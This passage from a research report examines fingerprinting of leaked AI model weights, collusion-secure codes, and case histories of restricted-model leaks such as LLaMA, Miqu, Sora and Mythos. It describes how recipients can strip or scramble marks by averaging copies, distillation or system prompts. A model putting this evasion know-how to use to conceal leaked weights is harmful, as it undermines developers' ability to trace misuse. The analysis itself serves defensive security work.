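Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning test was mild, at 300 steps of two examples each. Nasery and colleagues found that more of their keys disappeared as they trained on more examples, though at a slowing rate. A test on 600 examples is therefore weak evidence about a copy that has gone through a serious research project. Guo and colleagues trained on up to 100,000 examples, five times over, but calculated their success rate by assuming that 80% of the marked rows would still match.

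Heavy pruning also harms the model. Accuracy fell sharply once Guo and colleagues had removed more than 30% of the weights, so a thief who prunes half the weights to remove the mark may be left with a model of little use.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that most operators put in front of every conversation, can hide a fingerprint without harming the model. With a system prompt in place, Sun and colleagues missed Nasery and colleagues' fingerprint in 11 of 12 tests. Nasery and colleagues had seen the same problem, as only 55% of their keys still worked. Including a variety of system prompts in the training raised this to 98.5%. Sun and colleagues may have tested a version without this step.

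A recipient could also avoid using the marked weights by training a new model to imitate the leaked one, which is called distillation. Distillation erased every weight-based mark that Karim and colleagues tested. But Sun and colleagues' mark in maths answers carried over to the new model, even when only 5% of the training examples were about maths.

These tests mostly involve changes that people make for reasons other than avoiding detection, and someone who is trying to evade it is harder to catch. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a hostile operator could evade ten published schemes, including Perinucleus sampling, while keeping the model useful to its customers.

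Even so, a recipient who tries to remove a mark can't easily check whether it is gone, because only the developer knows the keys. The recipient also doesn't know how many kinds of mark the copy contains. A developer could put an identifier in the file, a pattern in the weights and secret pairs in the model's behaviour, and would need only one of them to survive. Not knowing whether any marks remain might deter a recipient with a career to lose, though none of these studies tested how recipients behave.

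### Leaks that nobody tests

All the success rates above apply only when the investigator already has a suspect model to test. Nasery and colleagues say that their method for checking on recipients assumes the recipients offer the model to the public. If a recipient gives the weights to a friend who runs them on a home computer, outsiders cannot prompt that copy. Liu and colleagues suggest that an owner could obtain a suspect's weights through a court order or buy a copy on the grey market, but the owner would first need a reason to suspect someone.

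If one leaked copy in five becomes public and the fingerprint identifies the recipient in 90% of those cases, the developer traces 18% of leaks. A perfect fingerprint would raise this to 20%, while finding twice as many leaked copies would raise it to 36%. Searching model-sharing sites and paying for tips may therefore be a better use of money than improving a fingerprint that already works fairly well.

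Fingerprints are best suited to leaks that spread widely, because the developer can get a copy of publicly posted weights and examine it. If a researcher sells the weights to a single buyer who keeps them offline, the developer may never learn of the leak.

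## Colluding recipients and proof of who leaked

A fingerprint is much easier to remove when two recipients work together. Their copies are the same except for the marks, so they can find the marks by comparing the copies. They can then scramble the marks, and the result may point to an innocent third recipient.

### What two recipients can do

Suppose a developer marks eight places in each copy of a model with a 0 or a 1, and gives Alice and Bob different strings:

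| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice can't tell the marked places from any others on her own. When she and Bob compare copies, they see that positions 2, 4 and 6 differ, and they can choose either value at each, so they can make eight different strings. They don't notice the marks at the other five positions, which are the same in both copies. Here they have taken position 2 from Alice and positions 4 and 6 from Bob. If the developer has issued all 256 possible strings, the mixed one belongs to a third recipient, Carol, and the developer will accuse her.

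If the marks are small changes to the weights, the colluders can skip the comparison and average the two copies. Where the developer raised a weight slightly for Alice and lowered it by the same amount for Bob, averaging restores the original value and removes the mark. Marks that both copies share survive. Developers often average related models to combine their abilities, a practice called model merging, which needs no training data and very little computing.

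### Codes that survive mixing

Dan Boneh and James Shaw's *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998) assumes that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, which is known as the marking assumption. It proves that a developer cannot mark copies with a code that always identifies a colluder and never accuses an innocent recipient. The proof takes any three recipients and builds a string from the value that most of them have at each position. Any two of the three could have made this string, because at every position at least one of the two has the majority value. Any one of the three could therefore be innocent.

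Collusion-secure codes allow a small risk of error instead. If no more than a chosen number of recipients, c, work together, the investigator will almost certainly identify at least one of them, and the chance of accusing any given innocent recipient is at most e. The other colluders may go unidentified.

Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each position, the developer secretly draws a proportion, such as 10%, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. When a copy leaks, the investigator scores every recipient against it, position by position. These are the scores at a 10% position in the later version of the code that Karim and colleagues use:

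| | Leaked copy has 1 | Leaked copy has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient has 1 | +3 | −3 |
| Recipient has 0 | −0.33 | +0.33 |

A recipient's score rises more for sharing a rare mark with the leaked copy than for sharing a common one. If the leaked copy has a 1, an innocent recipient has a 10% chance of scoring +3 and a 90% chance of scoring −0.33. The average is zero, as it is when the copy has a 0. Innocent recipients' scores therefore stay near zero whatever the colluders do, while the colluders' scores tend to rise because the leaked copy was made from theirs.

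The proportions have to vary. If they were all 50%, a match would score +1 and a mismatch −1. Three colluders would have the same value at about a quarter of the positions, where each would gain 1. At the rest, they could choose the value that only one of them had, so one would gain 1 and two would lose 1. Over four positions, the group would gain 3 and lose 3 on average, so the colluders would look like everyone else. At a 10% position, the same strategy raises each colluder's score by about 0.38 on average. The colluders don't know the proportions, so they can't tell where to use this strategy.

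Tardos's code needs 100 × c² × ln(1/e) positions, where c is the number of colluders, e is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, the logarithm rounds up from 13.8 to 14, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 positions. The chance of accusing none of the three colluders is then at most about 3 in 100,000.

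With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient could reach 1 in 1,000. Bringing it back to one in a million takes 18,900 positions. Protecting against six colluders instead of three takes 50,400 positions, so the number of colluders affects the required length more than the number of recipients does.

Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger later reduced the constant from 100 to 23.79, which shortens the code in the example to about 3,000 positions. But these lengths assume that the investigator can read every mark correctly. By a planning formula that Karim and colleagues give, the code has to be about twice as long if 15% of the marks flip, as they might after fine-tuning. Some fingerprints are much shorter than that, such as the 48-position ones that Fei and colleagues put into image generators.

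### Tests on AI models

Neural networks don't always obey the marking assumption. If Alice's copy outputs "cake" for a secret prompt and Bob's outputs "porridge", an average of the two copies might output "toast", which isn't evidence against Alice or Bob.

Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, tested this on models that classify small photographs. They considered federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, so each holds a copy it could leak. They gave each copy its own secret images and labels. When they averaged two copies, the resulting model was still accurate but had lost most of the secret labels.

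Their remedy is to simulate the attack while marking each copy. The developer averages the copy with five others, one at a time, and trains it so that each merged model gives a label belonging to one of the two copies. The developer also adjusts the secret images to make the labels easier to learn. All copies share the same 250 images, and a version of Tardos's code determines which label each copy should give.

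Nasery and colleagues considered colluders who keep their copies separate and send every customer's question to all of them. If no two copies shared a secret prompt, the colluders would notice whenever one copy gave an odd answer and could suppress it. The developer therefore puts each secret prompt and its planned answer in each copy with a probability of 24.3%, so that some pairs are in several copies. Whenever the suspect service gives a planned answer, the investigator gives a point to every copy that contains that pair, and at the end names the copy with the most points.

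With 2,048 pairs, each copy contains about 500, and any three copies share about 29. If three colluders refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, they still give the planned answers to those 29 prompts, so each scores 29 points. An innocent copy contains only about seven of the 29.

Nasery and colleagues tested this refusal strategy and three others: giving the answer that most copies gave, giving the one that fewest gave, and a worst-case strategy derived mathematically. In the worst-case strategy, colluders give some extra planned answers, spread evenly among their copies, because each one also adds to the scores of innocent copies. With 2,048 copies in circulation, detection was nearly perfect against all four strategies once there were more than 2,048 pairs. Nasery and colleagues did not name the model used in this test, and they left the combination of collusion and fine-tuning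 to future work.

They also proved that enough pairs will always expose at least one colluder, but their formula requires about 770 times as many pairs for five colluders as for three. They consider large groups unlikely because running five copies costs five times as much as running one. But a model merged from any number of copies costs no more to run than a single copy.

Nasery and colleagues tested merging only with unmarked models. When they averaged a marked Llama-3.1-8B equally with the unmarked original, 74% of its 1,024 pairs still worked. Only 12% did when the marked copy made up a fifth of the mixture. If three marked copies were merged equally, each would make up a third, so the share of its pairs that still worked might fall between those figures.

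Karim and colleagues tested averaging on the classifier that detects interference with satellite navigation and on one for photographs. They compared a 512-position code in the weights, designed for two colluders, with a 2,048-position code in the model's internal responses to secret inputs, designed for three. In this table, two figures in a cell are for two sets of data:

| Test | Model | Colluders | Groups in which the test identified nobody |
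|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Not named | 3, running their copies side by side | Almost none with more than 2,048 pairs |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | ResNet18, about 11 million weights | 2 or 5, averaging | None |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | VGG16, also a small image classifier | 2, averaging | None |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | VGG16 | 5, averaging | 54% |
| Karim and colleagues, 512 positions | ResNet-18 | 2, averaging | 8 of 720 pairs |
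| Karim and colleagues, 512 positions | ResNet-18 | 3, averaging | 5% and 25% |
| Karim and colleagues, 512 positions | ResNet-18 | 8, averaging | 85% and 100% |
| Karim and colleagues, 2,048 positions | ResNet-18 | 8, averaging | 24% and 0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by today's standards, has about 700 times as many weights as ResNet18. The image classifiers also choose from a fixed list of categories, whereas a chatbot generates open-ended text. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that generative models would need an extra step to convert their output into a form the tracing code can use.

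A model in federated learning is useful before training ends, and a participant can leak an early version. After 250 of the 1,500 training rounds, the ResNet18 model was only about one percentage point less accurate than the final one. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues merged pairs of copies of that early version and tested them with the final set of secret images, they failed to identify anyone in 72% of cases. With the images from round 250, they failed in 8% of cases, so a developer should keep every old set.

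Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues say that researchers often consider a 50% chance of detection enough to deter colluders, who can't work out their own odds of being caught. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues didn't test this deterrent effect in their experiments.

The tests support some practical precautions. A developer can design a code for two or three colluders but has to keep larger groups from forming. One person with two accounts counts as two colluders, so the developer needs to check identities before handing out weights. Sending out fewer copies also helps, because twenty recipients can form 190 pairs while five can form only 10.

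### Making merged copies useless

Fei and colleagues avoid the need for a long code by making sure that a merged copy doesn't work. Their method works because different weights can give the same result. Suppose one step of a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 in one copy, and by −2 and then by −3 in another. Both copies multiply the input by 6. But 2 and −2 average to zero, as do 3 and −3, so the merged copy would always give zero.

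The developer flips signs like this in each recipient's copy, rescales some weights and changes their order. Fei and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator with more than a billion weights, marking only the small part that turns the model's internal representation into a picture. They measured quality with the FID score, which is lower when images look more like real ones. A single marked copy scored 24. Two averaged copies scored 80 with the protection and 24 without it. Mixing in even 10% of a second copy badly damaged the pictures, and so did combining up to 20 copies or picking each weight at random from one of two copies.

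The protection does not help identify the colluders. The fingerprint in a merged pair matched each colluder's at about 75% of positions, as expected, because two random strings agree at half their positions and the scrambled marks at the other half match by luck half the time. At a threshold that wrongly confirmed one image in 10,000, only 47% of the merged model's images could be confirmed as a colluder's.

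Colluders who repaired the merged copy would therefore have a good chance of escaping. They needn't try every possible ordering and sign change, although Fei and colleagues argue that repair is impractical because there are too many to try. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that software can match up the corresponding parts of two separately trained networks so that their average still works. Two copies of the same model should be easier to match, but Fei and colleagues did not test that attack.

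### A match identifies a copy

A match doesn't identify the leaker, so an accused recipient can offer other explanations. An outsider may have stolen the copy from the recipient's server, or a colleague with access to the same disk may have taken it. The developer's own staff could have leaked it before delivery. A dishonest developer, which knows every mark, could also make a second copy with a critic's marks and post it online. Karim et al. and Rodríguez-Lois et al. both assume an honest provider, and the latter call this assumption restrictive.

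A bad code can also implicate innocent people without anyone meaning to frame them. Karim and colleagues tried an older type of anti-collusion code on the same averaged copies, and it accused an innocent participant in about half the cases, while their own scheme accused none. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set their limit for false accusations at one in a million and saw none in their main experiments. However, they got false accusations against particular participants after heavy pruning and retraining when they used a different setting, which an earlier study had found better suited to neural networks.

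To check their formula, they also loosened the limit on false accusations to 10% and tested 250 unrelated, unmarked models. The test accused someone in 8.4% of cases, close to the limit. That is reassuring about the formula, but it also shows that false accusations add up when an investigator tests many models. If a developer examines 500 public models a year and allows a 1-in-1,000 risk each time, the chance of at least one false accusation could be as high as 39%. As with a long list of recipients, Karim and colleagues recommend dividing a total limit among the tests. To keep the annual risk at 1 in 1,000, this developer would have to allow only 1 in 500,000 per model.

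### Protecting recipients from the developer

One remedy is for the developer to give a neutral party a hash of the recipient's marks when it delivers each copy, and for the recipient to sign a receipt for the file. After a leak, the developer then can't claim that the marks it found were assigned to somebody else. In Karim and colleagues' design, a judge holds the information needed to check the marks against this record.

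The developer should lodge the secret proportions too, because a dishonest provider could change them afterwards to raise an innocent recipient's score, as Ana Charpentier, Caroline Fontaine and colleagues pointed out in *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes* (2011). For secret prompts, Nasery and colleagues suggest computing each planned answer from the prompt and a secret key, so that nobody can search someone else's model for convenient answers and present them as marks.

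Lodging the marks doesn't stop the developer from making a second copy with the same marks. Asymmetric fingerprinting, which Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter introduced in 1996, addresses this by keeping the recipient's finished copy hidden from the developer, who therefore can't reproduce it. For example, the developer might prepare two versions of each marked piece of the model, one for 0 and one for 1. A cryptographic procedure called oblivious transfer then lets the recipient collect one of the two without the developer learning which. The developer can learn enough of the resulting string of 0s and 1s to identify a suspect, but the rest stays hidden until a judge compares it with the leaked copy.

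This works best for marks that the developer can write into separate pieces of the file. Training the marks in, as Nasery and colleagues do, changes weights throughout the model, so there are no separate pieces to choose between. It would be simpler for the custodian to mark and deliver the copies, but recipients would then have to trust the custodian not to frame them.

None of these methods can show whether a researcher leaked a copy or had it stolen. To establish that, investigators need records of who handled the copy. If each researcher has a personal copy, as Boston University requires for AlphaFold 3, a match at least narrows the search to one person's files. The institution can keep the copy on a server that records every login and large transfer. The developer needs equivalent records for its own staff, and should delete its version of each marked copy after delivery, because otherwise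 the accused can argue that the leak came from the developer.

### How much proof a sanction needs

A match should be enough for a temporary suspension, which needs only reasonable suspicion, but a ban or a lawsuit needs stronger evidence. Karim and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scheme, treating a high score as a lead until a separate calculation confirms that the risk of a false accusation is within the limit.

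In an English or American civil court, the developer has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. The House of Lords confirmed in *Re B* (2008) that this standard doesn't rise with the seriousness of the allegation. Suppose that of every ten leaks traced to a researcher's copy, the researcher was responsible for four, a colleague for three and an outside thief for three. Tracing a leak to that copy would not be enough to prove a case against the researcher, who would be innocent six times out of ten. It might be enough against the university if the university had promised not to pass the model on, because its own people would be responsible seven times out of ten. A security clause could also make the university liable for some of the thefts.

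A criminal court would want proof beyond reasonable doubt, so prosecutors would need evidence such as transfer records, messages or payments.

No general rule sets the standard of proof for a ban. The use agreement may let the developer decide for itself, but that discretion can have legal limits. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), BP had refused to pay death benefits after deciding that an engineer lost at sea had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held that the decision was unreasonable because BP lacked strong enough evidence for such a serious finding. A developer that permanently bans a researcher for leaking weights makes a similarly serious finding, and in the earlier example the ban cost the researcher about $307,000. It would be fair to require at least the civil standard, some evidence besides the match, and a chance for the researcher to reply. Banning the institution until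 it fixes its security requires less proof, because the developer doesn't have to decide who took the copy.

A lawsuit also requires the developer to disclose more than a ban does. American federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method is unreliable, and they may ask whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. The defence will want to examine the marks and the secret proportions. Karim and colleagues warn that disclosing these can undermine the calculation that protects innocent recipients. Disclosure could also help other recipients remove their marks, so a developer with many copies still in circulation may prefer to show the evidence to a neutral expert and settle for a ban.

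## What happened when restricted AI models leaked

The public record appears to contain no lawsuit by an AI developer against a recipient who leaked its model, so no court has yet had to decide between fingerprint evidence and a researcher's denial. But since 2022, outsiders have gained access to at least five models that developers had restricted to chosen researchers, testers or customers. In three cases they obtained the weights, and in the other two they used a model that stayed on the developer's machines.

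### LLaMA: a week from release to leak

Meta's LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many benchmarks. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, that version could run on a single data-centre chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

Meta began taking requests on 24 February 2023 and said that it would approve researchers case by case. Applicants filled in an online form, and those Meta accepted got a link to download the files. Meta received more than 100,000 requests and gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers, according to The New York Times (2023). The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

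It is hard to keep a secret among 4,000 people. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them would do so. For Meta to bring that down to 5%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have had to be 1 in 78,000. The model leaked after a week, when some of the 4,000 may not have received it yet.

The Verge reported that a torrent of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening before and gives the poster's name as "llamanon". Someone then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta would not discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. It said only, in a press statement, that some people had "tried to circumvent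 the approval process".

### The identifier in the files

Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left a "unique identifier code" in the model, and that the code existed specifically to track down leakers. It gave no source for either claim.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model, gave a better account in a 6 March interview with The Verge, and published the transcript on GitHub under the username shawwn. Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link to Meta's servers. Presser used it to download the model in about half an hour and told everyone else about the link. Meta shut it off within two hours.

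The "identifier" was probably the link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, which the leaker had accidentally included in the torrent. That part of the account is fairly well supported because Presser saw the link and used it. But Presser was guessing that Meta generated a separate link for each person and kept a list, and said it would be shocking if Meta hadn't checked the list for a match. Meta has not confirmed that the links were personal or that it looked for a match.

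The weights probably carried no mark identifying the recipient. Machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. If they matched exactly, the link was the only thing in the torrent that could distinguish one recipient from another, and a more careful leaker would have deleted it.

Even tracing a personal link would have led only to an application form, possibly with a false name on it. Meta has not named a source or announced a ban or a lawsuit, though it may have dealt with the person privately.

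Recipients may not have known that the link could identify them, in which case it couldn't have deterred them from leaking the model. Google, by contrast, tells AlphaFold 3 applicants on the request form that each file has its own identifier.

### What the takedown notices did

Within days of the leak, Meta was asking websites to remove copies, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face was warning users not to upload the weights.

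The best-documented notice, dated 20 March, was sent to GitHub by a contractor called OpSec Online for Meta (2023). It targeted llama-dl, Presser's page with a script for downloading the model. OpSec Online claimed that Meta owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA. It also claimed that most copies of the page infringed in the same way, so GitHub processed the notice against the whole network of 403 repositories.

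The 403 were one page and the copies that other users had made of it, and the files were stored elsewhere. About 90 minutes after Presser began replacing Meta's dead link, a complete copy was on a commercial storage service and the script pointed to it. By the time of the interview, the announcement had more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model. By 20 March the torrent had been in circulation for 17 days.

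The notices probably made respectable companies hesitate to build products on the model, since its owner was sending legal threats. They made the files harder to find on large platforms but did not affect the copies people already had.

### Why Meta had little reason to pursue the leaker

Meta defended its release strategy, telling Vice that it balanced "responsibility and openness". *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would continue its open research practices.

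On 6 June 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senior Republican and Democrat on a Senate subcommittee for technology and law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the leak had happened (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or a controlled computing space instead. They also requested any takedown notices and legal letters. The senators described the protections as "seemingly minimal" and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

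That last remark may explain the lack of a known penalty better than any difficulty with tracing. Fortune (2024) reported that LLaMA became popular with developers after the leak, because it was free and among the best models available, and that two of Meta's senior researchers then pushed for its successor to be fully open. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including most businesses. It would have looked odd for Meta to sue a researcher in the meantime for spreading the first version.

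Little documented harm followed, which also weakened the case for pursuing anyone. After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that nobody had documented such a wave from earlier models. Three months later, the senators' examples of how people had used LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot, Alpaca, which its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. Criminals may have used the model without anyone noticing, since Meta could not monitor the copies.

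Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would make it harder for people to release things in future. If she is right, much of the harm from the leak fell on researchers who had kept their promises, and hardly any on the leaker.

### Stable Diffusion and Miqu

The London company Stability AI developed the image generator Stable Diffusion with academics in Munich and the company Runway. On 10 August 2022 it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and on 22 August it released them to the public. The weights leaked on 4chan between those dates, as TechCrunch reported in *Deepfakes for all* (2022). Stability AI did not announce that it had marked the copies or searched for the source. It had little reason to search for long, since the leak came at most 12 days before the public release.

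Collaborators may disagree about whether a release is a leak. In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway replied that it had helped create the model and was entitled to publish it, and Stability AI soon withdrew the request. Partners who build a model together should therefore specify in their agreement who may publish it and when.

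Of the five developers, only the French company Mistral has publicly traced a leak to its source. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and enthusiasts noticed that its writing closely resembled that of Mistral's commercial models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on social media that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 for a few customers.

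The case is weaker evidence for fingerprinting than it appears, because Mensch didn't say what the mark was or whether it had identified the customer. If all the customers' copies had the same mark, the company would have needed other evidence, such as a confession or an email, to find the employee. Mensch also didn't say how many customers had the model. If only three did, the company might have been able to find the source with a few phone calls.

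Mistral finished training the model by late September 2023, so the leak came at most about four months after the first customers could have received it. The terms those customers agreed to are not public. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee and announced no penalty. He suggested on the file's Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and did not demand that Hugging Face delete the file.

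Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was already out of date and people were comparing it favourably with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was good publicity for a company less than a year old. Mistral presumably also wanted to keep the customer, since a developer that sells early access has a commercial reason to be lenient when a client's employee misbehaves.

### Sora and Mythos: access without the weights

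In the two cases of hosted access, nobody got a copy of the model, so the developer could still switch the leak off.

OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 and gave early access to safety testers and later to hundreds of artists. On 26 November, a group calling itself "Sora PR Puppets" put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through the testers' access. In an open letter, the group complained that artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a company worth $150 billion, and that testers needed OpenAI's approval to share what they made. By the group's account, OpenAI shut down early access for every artist after about three hours.

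OpenAI could probably have worked out from its logs whose access the page was using. Closing all access was quicker and also guarded against another tester opening a new page, but it shut out hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. Several artists had signed the letter under their own names, although a signature doesn't show who set up the page. OpenAI announced no penalty against any of the signers.

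The threat of losing access was a weak deterrent for these testers. They thought the arrangement exploited them, and OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the protest. A higher chance of being traced would not have deterred them either, because they wanted the public to know what they had done.

Anthropic's Mythos is a more serious case because the company had restricted the model to prevent its use in cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. A private online chat group gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

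In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that the group reportedly got into a system connected to Anthropic through one member's job with a contractor. They then guessed where the new model was, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If that account is right, the contractor's login gave access to more than the job required, and Anthropic could have prevented the breach by limiting each login to named models, whatever its contracts said about penalties.

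Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* (2026) reported that the group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Its members reportedly did not use Mythos for cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group still had access when Bloomberg ran its story on 21 April.

The group kept using the model for up to three weeks, even though logs should make hosted access the easiest kind to police. Anthropic either didn't detect the group or detected it and didn't stop it. The requests came through a contractor's environment and, by the group's own account, had nothing to do with hacking, so a classifier for dangerous prompts would have had little to flag. Checking each user against the access list for Mythos would have been more useful.

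Anthropic has announced no penalty for the contractor or the worker. The source who described the breach to Bloomberg asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also inferred that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The claim about China is speculation, but his point about the number of people with access also applies to LLaMA. A scheme with 40 institutions can easily have as many potential leakers as one with 4,000 individual researchers.

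Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not cut off everyone else's access. The industrial-security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco were among the early testers who still had the preview in June, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). By then a US export order had closed other versions of the model and ended access for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA had no reported breach, yet it lost more than anyone is known to have lost over the April intrusion.

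Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved Mythos or the closely related Fable models, and that was illicit distillation. This is only mildly reassuring about what outsiders did with Mythos, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or novel and could only include operations it had detected.

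### Restricted models with no known leak

Three other restricted releases have no publicly known leak, though they differ a great deal in how much that means.

OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. In August it announced that it was sharing the model with four research organisations, including Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, and published a template of the legal agreement so that others could apply for a partnership. It released the model to everyone on 5 November.

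Four partners over about eleven weeks is too small a test to show much. Even if each of them had a 50% chance of leaking the model, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of them did. They also had little reason to leak it, because two researchers from Brown University published their own replica two days after OpenAI announced the partnerships.

Meta's OPT-175B is a better comparison. In May 2022, nine months before LLaMA, Meta offered it to approved researchers for non-commercial use and released smaller versions openly. Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its previous large language models. So the terms were much the same, but LLaMA leaked within a week, while OPT-175B has no known leak in four and a half years.

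That difference can be explained by the models but not by their terms. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, and running it in 2022 required a server with several expensive chips. The smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes, and hobbyists had it working on a home graphics card within days. LLaMA was also much better for its size. Few members of the public would have wanted OPT-175B or been able to use it, so few would have thanked someone for leaking it.

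AlphaFold 3 has the most persuasive record of the three. Google DeepMind has given its weights to academics on request since November 2024, and the file fits on a memory stick, but after two years no public leak is known. The announced identifier may be part of the reason. This is the only clear case here in which recipients knew about a mark in advance.

There are other explanations, though. Academics who want AlphaFold 3 can ask for their own copy. Drug companies, which can't, had the most to gain from a leaked copy, but their lawyers would warn against using one. From November 2024 they also had a legal alternative in Boltz-1, a similar model from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that allows commercial use. Google could have measured the mark's effect by marking only half the files, telling recipients which half, and comparing leaks between the two groups. Nobody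 has run such a trial.

For all three models, "no known leak" means only that nobody has published the weights where others noticed. The five known leaks are also a skewed sample. In each, somebody openly posted the model or access to it, or showed it to a journalist, and in none did the developer announce the leak first. The known cases therefore mostly involve people who wanted an audience, and they probably under-represent people who wanted money or a private copy.

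None of the developers has published the results of a random audit of recipients, which might have turned up some of the private copies.

### Sources found and penalties imposed

| Model | Who had access, and on what terms | Way to identify the source | Time until the known leak | Source found | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Researchers who applied, for research | None announced | At most 12 days | No | None |
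| LLaMA (2023) | About 4,000 researchers, non-commercial | Probably a personal download link | About 7 days | None announced | None; takedown notices to websites |
| Miqu (2024) | Selected customers, terms not public | A mark of an unspecified kind | At most about 4 months | Yes, a customer's employee, not named | None |
| Sora (2024) | Safety testers and hundreds of artists, who needed approval to share videos | Account credentials | 9 months | The group announced itself | Access closed to all the artists |
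| Mythos (2026) | About 40 companies, for defensive security | Account credentials and logs | Same day | Press reports pointed to a contractor's worker, not named | None |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Four research organisations, under a signed agreement | None announced | No known leak | – | – |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Approved researchers, non-commercial | None announced | No known leak | – | – |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Academics who apply, non-commercial | Identifier in each file | No known leak | – | – |

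In five known leaks, only Mistral publicly traced the source, and it withheld the person's name. No developer has publicly named and punished an individual for leaking a restricted model.

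## Enforcement in genomic, statistical and platform data sharing

Providers of sensitive research data have enforced use agreements for longer than AI developers have, and some publish the results. NIH runs the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data from thousands of studies. NIH published a short account of every violation that it knew of from 2007 to 2018, along with its response.

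### Eleven years of violations at NIH

By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, or 0.1% of approved requests, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Fewer than half were breaches by the people who had received the data. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each case, and they divide roughly like this:

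| Who made the mistake | Cases | Example | Fixed suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers using the data, or their institutions | 18 | Doing a study that the request didn't mention | 14 |
| Researchers submitting data to NIH | 8 | Including 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing | 0 |
| NIH's staff or software | 12 | Recording a refused request as approved | 0 |

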